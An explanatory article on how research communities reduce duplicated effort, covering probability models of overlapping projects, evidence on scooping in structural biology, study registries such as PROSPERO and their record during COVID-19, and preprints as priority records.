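# Mechanisms for reducing duplicated effort in research communities

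## What duplicated effort is and what information would prevent it

Duplicated effort in research is work on a question that someone else is answering, or has already answered, in substantially the same way. It happens because researchers mostly choose their own projects and see only part of what others have planned, finished or given up. Several tools help them see more. Study registries list projects before the work begins, and preprints, which are papers made public before peer review, share results sooner than journals do. Other tools include public lists of open problems, boards where people announce what they are working on, archives of failed experiments, and agreements among funders. Most of these are forms of disclosure, which means making plans, partial progress, results or failures available to people outside the team. The same need has come up in alignment research, the attempt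 to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Projects in that field are short, much of the work stays private, and AI agents now do part of the research.

Some duplicated effort does no harm. Duplication is wasteful when it adds less than the same effort would have added on another available question. Recognising wasteful duplication therefore requires knowing what else the team could have done, as well as what the project itself involved.

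### Duplication, replication and parallel attempts

Replication repeats a study on purpose to test whether its result holds. *When and how to replicate systematic reviews* gives an example involving systematic reviews, which find and assess all the research on one question by a method stated in advance. The World Health Organization, the World Bank and others had recommended regular deworming for children in regions where worms are endemic. A review from Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of health care, found no important effect on the main outcomes, and many experts disputed it. A second team reviewed the question independently and confirmed the finding. Cochrane has rules against duplicated reviews, but commentators judged this repeat necessary because so much policy depended on a disputed answer.

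Parallel attempts by different methods also fall outside the definition. If two teams look for a proof of the same conjecture, one by hand and one by computer search, the failure of the hand proof gives little reason to expect the search to fail. Double funding, in which two funders pay for one piece of work that a team carries out once, wastes money but does not duplicate the work. A team that reports the same data in two articles without saying so does not repeat the work either. *Definition, harms, and prevention of redundant systematic reviews* (Puljak and Lund, 2023) discusses this practice as a form of self-plagiarism.

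The borders are hard to draw in practice, even for systematic reviews, whose questions follow a standard form. Puljak and Lund found no agreed definition of a redundant review and no agreement on how much overlap is acceptable. They quote a rule of thumb from the methodologist David Moher, who thought two or three similar reviews on a topic reasonable and four or more "definitely" too many. *Natural product extracts for ischemic stroke* applies a stricter test to reviews of stroke treatments: a later review counts as "excessive replication" if it covers the same patients, treatment and comparison as an earlier one and its authors give no reason for repeating the work. Two assessors can usefully apply this test separately and compare answers, but a review that adds no new information would pass if its authors gave any reason for repeating the work.

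### Twenty researchers and twenty problems

A small calculation shows when overlap is expensive. Suppose twenty researchers face twenty equally good problems, and each picks one at random without knowing what the others picked. A given researcher passes over a given problem with probability 19/20, so all twenty pass over it with probability (19/20)²⁰, or about 0.36. The expected number of problems that get any attention is

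$$20\left[1-\left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{20}\right]\approx 12.8,$$

and about 7.2 get none.

Now let each attempt succeed with probability 0.3, independently of every other attempt. The chance that a given researcher both picks a given problem and solves it is 0.3/20 = 0.015. The expected number of solved problems is then

$$20\left[1-(1-0.015)^{20}\right]\approx 5.2.$$

With one researcher per problem, the expected number of problems solved would be 20 × 0.3 = 6. If everyone on a problem uses the same method and they all succeed or fail together, extra researchers add nothing, and the expected number falls to 0.3 × 12.8 ≈ 3.8.

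| How the twenty spread out | Problems attempted | Solved, independent attempts | Solved, identical attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per problem | 20 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| At random over all twenty | 12.8 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| At random over the same five | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The loss from overlap depends on how similar the attempts are. A count of projects on the same topic leaves this out, so it can exaggerate the loss. In the random case, about 62 percent of researchers share their problem with someone else, but the loss is only 13 percent of the achievable total when the attempts are independent, compared with 36 percent when they are identical.

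The same arithmetic applies when one researcher is choosing a problem. A second independent attempt on a problem adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 expected solutions, because it matters only if the first attempt fails. An attempt on an untouched problem adds 0.30. So it is better to join a problem someone is already working on if it is worth more than about 1.4 times the untouched one, provided the newcomer's method is truly different. If the method is the same, the second attempt is useful only as a check on the first, however valuable the problem is.

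### Why private choice produces overlap

Researchers judge problems by much the same signs of importance, so they crowd onto the same ones more than they would if they chose at random. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured this crowding in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They predicted how many citations each structure would attract from facts a researcher would know in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Teams were 60 percent more likely to race for structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations than for those at the 10th, a difference of 4 percentage points. Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they randomly varied how promising a hypothetical project sounded. Researchers from several fields expected more competitors on the more promising projects.

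The case for that crowding is weak in structural biology, although some of it could be worthwhile under the 1.4 rule. A protein's structure is a question with one right answer, and the teams use consistent experimental methods, so their attempts are closer to the identical end of the table.

Priority, the credit for making a result public first, gives researchers in a crowded area a reason to keep quiet about their work instead of talking to each other and spreading out across different questions. A team that loses priority because another team working on the same question publishes earlier has been scooped. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) compared surveys of American academics from 1966 and 1998 in mathematics, physics and experimental biology. The share who did not feel safe discussing their current research with everyone doing similar work rose from 49 to 72 percent overall,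 and from 55 to 87 percent in experimental biology. Worry that a rival would publish first was the strongest predictor of secrecy in the 1998 data, ahead of industry funding and of patenting, which showed no overall effect. This pattern fits the incentive that priority creates, but the later survey was small (399 people, some of them in a field outside the comparison), and a correlation cannot establish that the worry causes the secrecy.

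Researchers are often silent about current work but fairly open about finished work. *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results* (Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 7,000 researchers. Around 75 percent of biologists, mathematicians and social scientists shared results before final publication, according to Physics World's *most researchers disclose their results before publication*. Those who shared least worried most about rivals. A result shared a few months before the journal version can stop a new project from starting, but it comes too late for a team that has spent the same two years on the same question.

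*Prisoner's science* describes such teams as facing a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the choice that is best for each side leaves both worse off. When two teams suspect each other's existence, a team that stays silent can learn from an open rival's plans while keeping its own lead, and it avoids giving its ideas to a silent rival for nothing in return. Silence therefore looks safer whatever the rival does, but both teams would gain from sharing their plans, since they could divide the work or publish together.

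Researchers can escape the dilemma when disclosure itself earns credit. In the survey by Thursby and colleagues, respondents' reasons for sharing included getting early credit, finding new collaborators and deterring competitors. A dated public record can serve all three purposes. Whether researchers willingly use a tool or avoid it depends in large part on whether they benefit from disclosing.

A community can also assign problems instead of letting individuals choose them. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) describes how the US government's Protein Structure Initiative paid laboratories from 2000 to 2015 to work through lists of proteins, without pressure to write many papers. This comes close to the one-per-problem row of the table. It suits questions that someone can list in advance and assign, which excludes most research.

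### How often scientists are scooped, and what it costs them

In Hagstrom (1974), *Competition in Science*, more than 60 percent of a sample of American scientists reported that another scientist had published a discovery of theirs first at least once in their careers. About a third worried that this would happen to their current work. Even a small risk per project can produce a career figure this high, since a scientist who runs thirty projects, each with a 3 percent risk, has a 60 percent chance of being scooped at least once.

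Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, also found a rate of three percent for the last stage of a project in structural biology. Their evidence comes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where journals require scientists to deposit structures before publication. The archive keeps each deposit hidden until release, usually two to six months later. When two teams each deposit the same structure before the other's release, neither can have copied from the archive, and the order of release shows which team won. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 5 percent of all projects.

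The 5 percent figure is a lower bound because it covers only pairs of teams that had both finished. Among the cases with usable dates, Hill and Stein counted 1,778 in which the losing team had collected its data but not yet deposited a structure, and 979 in which it had deposited one. Neither count includes teams that dropped their projects when they learned they had been beaten.

The losers of late races were 2.6 percent less likely to publish and nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Their papers received 21 percent fewer citations, a 56 to 44 split between winner and loser. Most of this gap came from journal placement, and within the same journal it shrank to 4 percent. Papers released within a month of the winner's lost nothing, while those eight months behind lost about half. The teams' visible characteristics barely predicted which would win, so the comparison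 is closer to a causal estimate than most evidence on scientific rewards. It is less clear how well the results apply to other fields. The second paper may lose less where papers on one question differ more from each other than two structures of one protein do.

Scientists expect scooping to be far more common and more damaging than Hill and Stein measured. The 822 structural biologists they surveyed put the chance that a rival would scoop a finished, very promising project at 27 percent, but the measured rate was 8 percent in the most comparable cases. Respondents also expected being scooped to reduce citations by 59 percent. Hill and Stein concede that part of the gap may reflect a looser idea of what counts as the same project. The fear is still real. In *Sometimes you’re the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped*, the biologist Jin-Soo Kim writes that a scooped scientist's months or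 years of work "will have led to nowhere", whereas 85 percent of the scooped projects in the archive reached publication. If fear keeps scientists quiet about their work, exaggerated fear keeps them quieter than their own interest requires. Some journals now try to reduce the penalty for being scooped. *PLOS Biology*, for example, considers papers that confirm or extend a recently published study.

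Other surveys have examined whether disclosing work early leads to being scooped. According to *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 37 percent of psychologists who had never registered a study plan in advance feared that a rival would scoop them. Of those who had registered one, 4.7 percent (nine people) said they had been scooped as a result. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* cites a survey of users of bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, in which about 2 percent said they had lost priority or the chance to publish in their preferred journal because of a preprint. People who disclose may be those least at risk, so these figures do not establish the risk for everyone else. A much smaller study, *On the Lack of Consensus over the Meaning of Openness*, also suggests that disclosure is not the usual cause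 of scooping. Of six respondents with experience of being scooped, four described two teams working independently, and only one described theft.

The 21 percent penalty measures the loss to a scientist, which differs from the loss to the research community because science as a whole loses nothing when citations move from the second paper to the first. The community's direct loss is the second team's time and money, minus the value of the confirmation. Hill and Stein cite an estimate of $120,000 to redo a typical structure, which would put the cost of the 1,668 surplus projects in the late races at about $200 million. The race also has a larger indirect cost. Fearing duplication, teams finished the most promising structures over two months faster and at markedly lower quality, and other scientists later ran new experiments to improve them. Hill and Stein estimate that this rework has cost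 $2.3 to $6.6 billion since 1971.

### What each tool tells a researcher

The twenty researchers in the example have a complete and accurate list of open problems, but they leave seven untouched because they don't know each other's choices. If they chose one after another and saw the earlier picks, they would cover all twenty problems. Tools for reducing duplication differ in which missing information they provide.

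| Information | Tools that carry it | Duplication it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| What is worth doing | Lists of open problems | Crowding on a few familiar questions |
| Who intends to do it | Registries, project boards, funders' records | Two teams starting the same project |
| Partial progress | Early talks, shared notes, working drafts | Long parallel work on the same steps |
| Results | Preprints and other early publication | Starting on a question that has an answer |
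| Failures | Reports of negative results | Repeating a dead end |

Researchers make their plans public in two main ways. In prospective registration, they enter a study in a public record before carrying it out. A claim is a simpler public statement that a named person or team is working on a listed problem. Both can prevent overlap before either team has done much work, but both require researchers to disclose their plans when they have the most reason to keep them secret, because another team could still publish first.

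Negative results are findings that a method did not work or that an expected effect did not appear. In the arithmetic above, seven attempts in ten fail, so a community that published only its successes would hide most of what it had learned. Anyone who repeated a hidden failure with identical methods would fail again. Hill and Stein mention undisclosed dead ends as a recognised cause of inefficient duplication.

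### Four steps from information to a changed plan

A tool prevents duplication only if four things happen in turn:

1. Someone posts the information.
2. They post it in time, before the other team has spent most of its effort.
3. The person about to start a project finds it.
4. That person changes plans.

If each of the four steps succeeds seven times in ten, given the steps before it, all four succeed about one time in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). A rule that made everyone post would raise that only to about one in three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), because people can still post late, search badly or continue despite what they find.

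Puljak and Lund describe failures at each point for systematic reviews. Some teams never register their reviews. Others registered with PROSPERO, an international register of reviews, but a backlog delayed some entries by up to six months, until the register began releasing waiting entries automatically after thirty days. Some authors search the register poorly or not at all. Finding an entry may not help either, because many registered reviews are never published, and a reader cannot tell an active project from an abandoned one without writing to its authors. A team that is unsure may reasonably go ahead. In one sample of registered reviews about COVID-19, 13 percent were registered when PROSPERO already had a very similar plan, although applicants are asked about existing reviews.

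Even careful researchers can duplicate each other's work when their projects overlap in time. *Shunning the scoop* (Lynggaard, Littlefair and colleagues, 2022) describes how teams collecting animal DNA from the air discovered that they had independently done very similar research at the same time. They could not have learned of the overlap by searching the literature, because neither study had been published.

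The best evidence on whether people change plans comes from races to solve protein structures. Hill and Stein compared teams that learned of a rival's structure before depositing their own with teams that learned afterwards. The early learners took 1.4 years longer on average between collecting their data and releasing their structure. They put more structures into their papers, wrote more about what the protein does, and more often used the winner's structure to help solve their own. Teams that had already deposited could do little of this, and the archive's rules required them to release within a year. Hearing of the rival's result before finishing therefore let teams turn a duplicate into something closer to a follow-up study. However, teams that gave up left no structure to count, so the early learners in the comparison may have been the more determined ones. The delay also hurt the early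 learners' citations, leaving them with a citation gap of 28 percent, compared with 21 percent for the late learners.

### What would count as evidence

Usage counts are the easiest figures to collect and the weakest evidence that a registry reduces duplicated effort. The number of entries shows that people post and the number of visits shows that people look, but neither shows that anyone dropped or changed a project.

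Self-reported savings come closer, since a user can say "I was about to do this and stopped". But even honest users have to guess what would otherwise have happened, and those who found the tool helpful are more likely to respond. An audit, in which researchers read a sample of projects and count near-copies, avoids guesswork about motives and shows how much duplication remains. It can show how much the tool removed only with a matching count from before the tool existed, or from a similar field without it. Puljak and Lund want registration of systematic reviews to be mandatory, but they call its effect on redundancy a hypothesis that still needs confirmation.

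A natural experiment supplies the missing comparison. It is a change, such as a new law, that affects some cases and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. One example is a change in US patent law that made applications public earlier. Researchers often analyse such events by difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one:

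$$\text{effect}=(A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}})-(B_{\text{after}}-B_{\text{before}}).$$

If near-copies fall from 20 to 12 percent of projects in the affected group A, and from 20 to 17 percent in the unaffected group B, the estimated effect of the change is a fall of 5 percentage points (8 minus 3). This estimate holds only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the change, which nobody can observe directly.

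Whatever method a study uses, a fall in the number of projects is not enough to show that researchers avoided repeats. A registration form may have put them off, they may have moved their work out of sight, or a rival's claim may have scared away a team with a better method. Suppose that ten of the twenty researchers in the example quit and the other ten still choose problems at random. Surplus attempts, meaning those beyond the first on each problem, fall by more than two thirds, from 7.2 to 2.0. But if attempts are independent, the number of solved problems also falls, from 5.2 to 2.8. To test a tool properly, evaluators therefore have to find out what the researchers who changed course worked on instead.

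## Registries of planned and ongoing studies

Medicine has the most developed study registries. ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine opened in 2000, lists studies that test treatments on people. PROSPERO, which the University of York opened in 2011, lists systematic reviews. A researcher who searches either one can learn of a project months or years before its results appear in a journal.

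### How researchers make and find an entry

A trial's sponsor or lead researcher registers it on ClinicalTrials.gov by filling in an online form with the condition, the treatment, the planned number of participants, the outcomes the trial will measure and the expected dates. Staff check the form for gaps and contradictions, but do not judge whether the trial is worth doing, and then publish the record under a permanent number. The record shows when it was first submitted, and earlier versions stay available, so readers can see what the team changed and when. Anyone can search by condition, treatment, place or stage of recruitment.

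*Where to prospectively register a systematic review* (Pieper and Rombey, 2022) notes that US and European law requires registration for certain types of trial. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for research on people, calls for registration before a study recruits its first participant. Neither the laws nor the code applies to systematic reviews, which work from existing studies.

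*The nuts and bolts of PROSPERO* (Booth, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) describes how the register worked when it opened. One named member of the team entered the review question, the planned searches, the patients, treatments and outcomes of interest, and the expected dates. York staff checked within five working days that the entry was in scope and made sense. The system automatically dated every record and revision and kept the old versions. On the planned completion date it reminded the named contact, who could add a publication, move the date or mark the review as abandoned. Teams were supposed to register before they began screening studies for inclusion, but at first PROSPERO accepted entries as late as the end of data extraction, when they gave other teams little useful warning.

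PROSPERO's staff could not keep checking every form by hand as registrations grew. The register published 359 records in its first year and 6,458 in November 2024 alone (University of York, *Number of systematic reviews registered in PROSPERO passes 300,000*, 2025). A redesigned site, which opened in March 2025, publishes every submission automatically once all its authors have approved it (University of York, *A new and improved PROSPERO website has been launched!*, 2025).

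PROSPERO is no longer the only place to look for planned systematic reviews. Pieper and Rombey compared five registers that in early 2021 were open to any team planning one.

| Register | Review records, February 2021 | Fee per review | Staff check entries | Status of the review shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSPERO | 106,828 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Research Registry | 1,051 | £99 | Yes, after publication | Authors can add a link to the paper |
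| INPLASY | 1,446 | $20.90, or $12 for some countries | Yes | Yes |
| OSF Registries | About 4,150 | None | No | No |
| protocols.io | About 140 | None | No | No |

OSF Registries and protocols.io accept every type of study. Researchers outside medicine use OSF Registries to preregister experiments, which means recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Pieper and Rombey found that both sites offered only a plain text search and did not reliably list a contact address. PROSPERO had the best search tools of the five registers they compared, including a standard medical vocabulary, but an earlier evaluation had judged its search function poor. A careful team has to search more than one register, and Ferreira and colleagues (2026) recommend at least PROSPERO, INPLASY and OSF.

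Trial records are also scattered across registries. The World Health Organization runs a portal that gathers records from many of them. *Same same but different* describes one trial whose records, exported from ClinicalTrials.gov and from the portal, had so little in common in their titles, authors and other fields that standard software would have treated them as different studies. Software that cannot match two records of the same trial will have more trouble identifying separate trials that are similar.

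### What registration is for

Registration has three aims, and each has different requirements for a record. One is to expose selective reporting, in which researchers publish only the studies or outcomes that came out well. Another is to commit researchers to an analysis in advance, so that they cannot try several methods and report only the one that gives the answer they wanted. The third is to prevent unplanned duplication.

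| Aim | When the entry must exist | Whether it can stay private for a time | Who has to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expose selective reporting | Before anyone knows the results | Yes, if it becomes public later | Reviewers and readers of the finished paper |
| Fix the analysis | Before the team sees its data | Yes | Reviewers and readers of the finished paper |
| Prevent duplication | Before another team commits itself | No | Researchers planning a new study |

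AsPredicted, a preregistration service from the University of Pennsylvania, can hold researchers to their plans without showing those plans to others. As Pieper and Rombey describe it, a team receives a dated document that stays private until an author releases it. This protects the team from being scooped, but a rival planning the same study learns nothing from the document while it is private. The number of preregistered studies in a field is therefore a poor measure of how well its researchers can see each other's plans.

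The best-known registration rule was a response to selective reporting. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would consider a trial for publication only if the team had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule took effect in 2005. The editors worried that sponsors could leave unfavourable trials unpublished and so distort the evidence doctors relied on. If every trial is registered from its start, readers can notice when results are missing. Later laws that require sponsors to report their results address the same worry.

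PROSPERO's founders, Booth and colleagues, name reducing unplanned duplication as the register's first objective and transparency as its second. Booth (2013), in *PROSPERO’s progress and activities 2012/13*, gives the same order and explains that people planning or commissioning a review can check whether someone has already begun a relevant one. Stewart, Moher and Shekelle (2012), in *Why prospective registration of systematic reviews makes sense*, instead mention transparency and bias before duplication. Alison Booth, who led the register's design, later traced the idea to poor reporting and bias in reviews, problems made worse by needless duplication (Booth (2020), *Systematic review protocol registration and reporting guidelines*).

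Some of PROSPERO's design choices also serve transparency better than they prevent duplication. The founders discussed the timing of registration almost entirely as a question of bias. They also decided against including summary results, because people they consulted feared that posting results would jeopardise journal publication and that nobody could check the results posted. A team that finds the record of a finished but unpublished review can therefore read its plan but not its findings.

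It is much easier to test whether a registry exposes selective reporting than whether it prevents duplication. In a study that Booth describes, researchers compared 96 published reviews with their PROSPERO records and found discrepancies in the primary outcome, the main result a review sets out to measure, in 32 percent. Researchers cannot use this method to count the duplicates a registry prevents, because a review that someone decided not to start has no record or paper to compare.

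### Duplicated reviews in the COVID-19 pandemic

The most detailed study of duplication inside a registry comes from PROSPERO's staff. Early in the pandemic, its administrators noticed that teams kept registering reviews of the same questions. Beresford, Walker and Stewart (2022) counted the duplicates in *Extent and nature of duplication in PROSPERO using COVID-19-related registrations*. PROSPERO registered 3,013 COVID-19 reviews between March 2020 and January 2021, with a peak of 588 in April 2020. The study covered 1,054 of these reviews, in four of the register's seventeen COVID-19 categories: treatment, epidemiology, transmission and rehabilitation.

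Beresford and colleagues first grouped the records by keyword and title. They then read the 574 records with similar titles in full and compared their patients, treatments or exposures, comparators, outcomes and study designs. They found 195 records that closely matched at least one other. Of these, 57 were the first on their question, and they counted the other 138, or 13 percent of the whole sample, as duplicates.

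A review counted as a duplicate only if its team submitted it after a similar record had become public, because the team could not have seen a record still awaiting publication. The judgement of similarity was less strict. Two people independently compared the transmission and rehabilitation records and a sample of 100 epidemiology records, but only one person judged the rest, including all the treatment records, which supplied 98 of the 138 duplicates.

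Those 98 duplicates made up 20 percent of the treatment reviews, compared with 7.4 percent in epidemiology and 7.5 percent in transmission. None of the 29 rehabilitation reviews were duplicates. Teams crowded onto the treatments that were most in the news. Five of these account for 40 of the 98 duplicates: the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine (14), the drug tocilizumab (seven), blood plasma (seven), the drug remdesivir (six), and laying patients face down (six). Hill and Stein's structural biologists crowded together in the same way, but unlike these review teams, they mostly could not see each other's plans.

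Every applicant to PROSPERO had to choose one of three statements about existing reviews. The public record does not show these choices, but Beresford and colleagues looked them up for the 138 teams. They then sent each team a short questionnaire, and 41 replied.

| Statement chosen at registration | Duplicate records | Replies to the survey | Respondents who had seen similar reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
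| "Not similar" to an existing review | 85 | 18 | 10 |
| "Sufficiently different" | 48 | 21 | 21 |
| Similar, but repetition needed | 5 | 2 | 2, as their statement implies |

The eight remaining respondents said they had searched PROSPERO and found nothing on their topic. Some had used terms as broad as "COVID-19", which would have returned far too many records to read. Others gave more specific terms, and when Beresford and colleagues reran those searches, each one returned the similar reviews.

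### Which step failed

The counting rule includes only cases in which another team had posted its plan in time, so two of the four steps from information to a changed plan had always succeeded. PROSPERO published COVID-19 entries within 24 hours on working days, so they avoided the long delays that affected other reviews. The failure came in one of the other two steps, finding the entry or acting on it. In the survey, 33 of the 41 respondents had seen similar reviews and gone ahead, while eight had not found any.

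The survey's response rate was only 30 percent, and Beresford and colleagues warn that people with a good reason for repeating a review may have been more willing to reply. Teams that had chosen "sufficiently different" were over-represented. If we correct for this by assuming that the non-respondents in each row of the table resembled the respondents, about 100 of the 138 teams, or 73 percent, knew of a similar review. A more cautious count includes only the 53 teams that acknowledged an existing review at registration and the ten that chose "not similar" but later admitted to having seen one. That gives a minimum of 63 teams, or 46 percent, if the statements are taken at face value.

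A large share of the duplicates came from teams that knew about the earlier plan. Ninety percent of respondents had carried out a systematic review before. Most (87.5 percent) had no specific funding for the duplicate, so no funder had been in a position to ask whether the review was needed.

The study could not detect the many teams that never registered. Puljak and Lund cite a finding that only 25 percent of published reviews of COVID-19 treatments were in PROSPERO, so other teams could not have learned of the rest from the register. Among reviews of all kinds published in 2018, 32 percent reported a PROSPERO registration. Overall, review teams may well cause more duplication by not registering than by failing to act on what others have registered.

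The 13 percent also does not measure how much duplication the register prevented, because the study had no comparison group. A team that found a similar record and chose another question would not appear in the data. Beresford and colleagues would have counted the same 138 duplicates whether 400 teams had done that or only ten, but the register would have prevented about three quarters of potential duplicates in the first case and 7 percent in the second.

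### Repeats with a good reason

Some of the 138 may not have been wasteful. A review becomes out of date when new trials appear, which happened every week during the pandemic. An earlier review may also have used poor methods. Puljak and Lund accept both as grounds for repeating a review, provided the new team shows that the earlier one was inadequate or presents its own as an update. They would also like the new team to ask first whether the original authors plan an update. An update can also be redundant, for instance when the only new study is too small to change the conclusion of a large review. Cochrane therefore marks some of its reviews as "stable" so that other teams know a new search is unlikely to change the answer.

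Few of the teams surveyed in the COVID-19 study gave these reasons. Three cited the need to update the evidence and two cited the poor quality of earlier registrations. Even if all five were right, they made up only about one respondent in eight. The most common explanation, which 13 respondents gave, was that their review differed in its question or planned analysis. Some of these differences may have been real. Beresford and colleagues found many registration forms so badly completed that even experienced reviewers would struggle to tell whether two reviews were alike, which also makes an outsider's judgement that reviews are similar less reliable. But other respondents said they had searched different databases, which is a weak reason for a new review.

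One reason given for repetition was that nobody had yet completed or published a review on the question. Puljak and Lund cite a study which found that half of the pain reviews in PROSPERO remained unpublished and that most had an inaccurate status, and some Cochrane reviews took more than eight years to get from protocol to publication. A second team therefore has some reason to start its own review, unless it could find out the status of the first team's review by emailing them.

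The defence is weakest where a living review already covered the question. Living reviews add new studies as they appear, so they do not go out of date in the usual way. Beresford and colleagues found 24 reviews registered after a living review of the same question, seven of them after a single living review that covered all COVID-19 treatments.

### Whether registration reduces overlap

Meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of several studies, usually as part of a systematic review, often overlapped before registration became common. Siontis and colleagues reported in 2013 that two thirds of a sample of 73 meta-analyses overlapped with at least one other. In the training slides *PROSPERO for USC 3 Nov 2021* (2021), York uses this figure to argue for registration. PROSPERO held only 1,704 records in mid-2013, so the figure describes a field in which few teams registered.

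That two thirds and the 13 percent from the pandemic measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that registration works. Siontis and colleagues counted every meta-analysis that had a counterpart, including the first on its question. Counted the same way, the COVID-19 figure is 195 of 1,054, or 19 percent. The searches also differed, because Siontis and colleagues looked for any published counterpart, whereas the COVID-19 study looked only within one register over eleven months. A newer study of published work is less encouraging. McDonald and colleagues concluded in 2022 that most published systematic reviews of remdesivir for COVID-19 were redundant.

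No one appears to have published a before-and-after or controlled test of whether registration reduces overlap among trials, reviews or preregistered studies. Puljak and Lund write that for trials the effect may be difficult even to estimate. In *PROSPERO at one year*, the register's founders, Booth, Clarke and colleagues (2013), reasoned that it was already helping to avoid duplication because commissioners routinely searched it before ordering new reviews. But people can search, find a match and proceed anyway, as the pandemic study shows.

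The same evaluation recorded that, by February 2012, 266 account holders had begun a registration form without submitting it. Asked why, respondents said that they were undecided, that their review was not eligible or that they only wanted to see the form. Booth and colleagues do not list finding a similar review among the reasons. This is weak evidence about whether the register prevented duplicate reviews, because it was nearly empty at the time and anyone could search it without an account, so a team that found a match might never have reached the form.

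Some chances to test properly whether registration reduces duplication have already passed. The UK's National Institute for Health Research, which funds PROSPERO, made registration compulsory for reviews in one of its programmes in May 2011 and extended the rule to the others that November. A difference-in-differences estimate could in principle compare the programmes, but the gap lasted only six months and the register held few records at the time. The benefit of registering also goes mostly to other teams, so a comparison between funding programmes would miss cases where a funded team's entry stops an unfunded team elsewhere from repeating its work.

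### What registration costs

Registering a study takes each team little time. In the first-year survey, 79 percent of respondents said they completed the form in an hour or less, and 12 percent thought it took too long. Most had a written protocol to copy from. The form has since grown from 22 required fields to 28.

The longer projects take, the fewer duplicates registration has to prevent to be worth the time. Suppose a team spends one hour on the form and two hours searching for similar entries, and a review takes 500 hours. Registration saves as much time as it takes if it prevents one wasteful duplicate for every 167 reviews. Nobody has shown that PROSPERO achieves this, but the required rate is low. For projects of 60 hours, closer to the scale of some work in alignment research, the required rate rises to one in 20. In medicine, registration also guards against selective reporting.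 A field that registered only to avoid duplication would have to justify all the time spent by the duplicates it prevented.

Puljak and Lund worry that abandoned reviews left on the register, which they call "zombies", scare other teams away from questions nobody is working on. Counting duplicate reviews would not reveal this problem. One proposal is to email every team once a year and flag the entries of those who do not answer. Another is to have staff search the literature for each registration number, but PROSPERO told Puljak and Lund that it could not afford this with more than 170,000 records, and by March 2025 it had more than 325,000.

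### Making a registry stronger

Automatic matching would help teams that search badly, and the 2025 version of PROSPERO includes a form of it. *Guide to PROSPERO Registration* (Senarathne, 2025), written for a Sri Lankan university, lists a section of the new form in which applicants check for similar records already in the register. York has not published figures on whether this changes what applicants do. The field lacks a controlled test, which York could run by showing the list of similar records to a random half of applicants and comparing how many in each half withdraw or alter their plans.

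A research team has published a protocol for a tool to judge whether one systematic review duplicates another, but the tool does not yet exist, according to AlphaGalileo's *A New Tool to Spot Duplicative Reviews*. Language models may reduce the reading that such comparisons require. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares a study's registration with the resulting paper. The user chooses which features to compare, the program finds the relevant passages in each document by similarity of meaning, and a language model judges whether they agree. The software shows the passages so that the user can check the judgment. Cummins and colleagues built it to catch undisclosed changes of plan, but the same steps could compare two registrations with each other. Incomplete entries would limit any such tool. Booth compared 439 PROSPERO records with a standard checklist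 for review protocols and found only 53 percent of the expected details.

Matching does not stop a team that has seen the earlier review and wants to go ahead anyway, which was the more common case in the pandemic survey. Beresford and colleagues suggest requiring applicants to explain a planned repeat before they can register. PROSPERO already advised them to give their reasons, but only 33 of the 138 teams mentioned earlier registrations in their public record, and only four gave a reason for the repeat. A compulsory explanation would at least make a team compare its plan with the existing one, and it would show later readers what the second review was meant to add. It would stop few determined teams, since nearly anyone can find some difference between two reviews, and some of those it did stop might go ahead without registering.

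Someone therefore has to judge the explanation, and journals could do this. *JAMA Network Open* asks anyone submitting a systematic review to state in the cover letter whether the review is necessary and whether a similar one has been published in the past five years. Puljak and Lund welcome this but note that editors still have to verify the answers. Editors may not have time to do so. Cummins and colleagues cite a survey in which only 34.3 percent of peer reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. Journals also see the work only after it is finished, so rejecting a duplicate spares readers some confusion but doesn't recover the effort spent on it. Rejection saves effort only if the prospect of it deters other teams earlier.

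Ethics committees are well placed to prevent duplicate trials, because a trial needs their approval before it can recruit patients. A committee can ask for a search of the registries and refuse a trial that would expose people to risk without adding to what is known. Kim and Hasford argued in 2020 that committees would prevent redundant trials in Europe if they applied the existing EU regulation properly. But these committees review research on people, and systematic reviews have no participants, so most of the reviews listed in PROSPERO would never come before one.

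## Preprints and other early publication

Researchers publish their plans in registries and their results in preprints, which usually appear some months before the journal article. Posting a preprint takes little extra work because the authors have already written the manuscript for a journal. However, preprints come too late to prevent duplication between rivals who started at about the same time.

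### How a dated manuscript establishes priority

Two of the best-known preprint servers are arXiv, which the physicist Paul Ginsparg created in 1991, and bioRxiv, which Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory opened for biology in 2013. An author uploads a manuscript, and the server puts it online with a date and a permanent identifier. *A guide to preprinting for early-career researchers* compares this to prior art in patent law, which is public information that an inventor can no longer claim as new. If two teams later disagree about who found a result first, the date on the preprint is evidence anyone can check.

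Without preprints, the order in which two papers appear depends partly on how fast their journals work. Suppose one team finishes in January and another in April. If the first team's journal takes nine months and the second team's takes five, the second paper appears in September and the first in October. A preprint posted in January would show that the first team finished first. Such delays are normal. According to *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints*, a paper takes about four months to appear if the first journal it is sent to accepts it, and can take years if it is submitted to several journals in turn.

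The date protects a team only if other scientists notice it, and according to the same article, casual readers are likely to overlook who posted what and when. A rival who publishes in a prominent journal without citing the preprint may still get most of the credit.

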